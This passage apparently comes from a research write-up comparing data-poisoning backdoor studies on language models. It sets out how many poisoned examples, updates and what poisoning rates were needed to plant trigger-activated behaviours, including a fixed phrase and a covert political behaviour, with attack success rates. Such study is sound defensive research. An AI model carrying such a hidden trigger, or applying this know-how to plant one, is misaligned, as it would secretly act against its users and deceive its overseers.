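Part of the difference may come from how many examples each update uses. After their pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues suggested that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. The table converts three of the thresholds into updates, assuming that the *SilentCall* sweep used the study's standard batch size.

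| Experiment | Threshold | Examples per update | Updates with poison, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, switch to German | 50 to 90 poisoned examples | 1 | 50 to 90 |
| Lamerton and Roger, fixed phrase | 640 to 832 training examples | 8 | 80 to 104 |
| *SilentCall* | 750 poisoned examples, used twice | 32 | about 97 to 246 |

*SilentCall* uses up to 15 times as many poisoned examples as the German task, but at most about five times as many updates. The comparison is rough, because the models, learning rates and definitions of success also differ. None of these fine-tuning studies varied the batch size alone.

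Attack success probably also depends on how easily the model can recognise the trigger. A rare word at the end of a request is easy to recognise because no clean example contains it. The trigger in *SilentCall* is a small detail of the conversation, and every benign example contains the same detail with a different value. The model therefore has to learn which value matters, and this should take more examples.

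The planted behaviour can change the threshold far more than any of these factors. Lamerton and Roger used the same LoRA settings for their two backdoors. The fixed phrase took fewer than 900 training examples, while the political behaviour took a file of about 60,000 conversations to reach an ASR of about 70%. For a single word or phrase, the model has to learn only one response, but the political behaviour requires it to judge the user's intentions and write a suitable reply each time.

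Even for this complex behaviour, the poisoning rate had little effect. Lamerton and Roger lowered the rate by adding clean conversations while keeping the number of exposures to poisoned examples at about 48,000. The attack success rate was 61.5% at a poisoning rate of 12.5%, 64.5% at 6.25% and 55.5% at 3.125%, and these differences are within sampling error. The original model, trained on much less diluted data, reached 69.5%, so dilution may have had some effect, but that run was not part of the matched comparison.

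A threshold expressed as a poisoning rate can also reflect the number of poisoned examples. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model began to work occasionally at a poisoning rate of 2.7% and worked reliably at 4.2%, with highly variable results in between. Every run lasted 200 updates, so the model trained on more poisoned examples at higher rates. The paper states that both figures apply only to its model, dataset and training settings.
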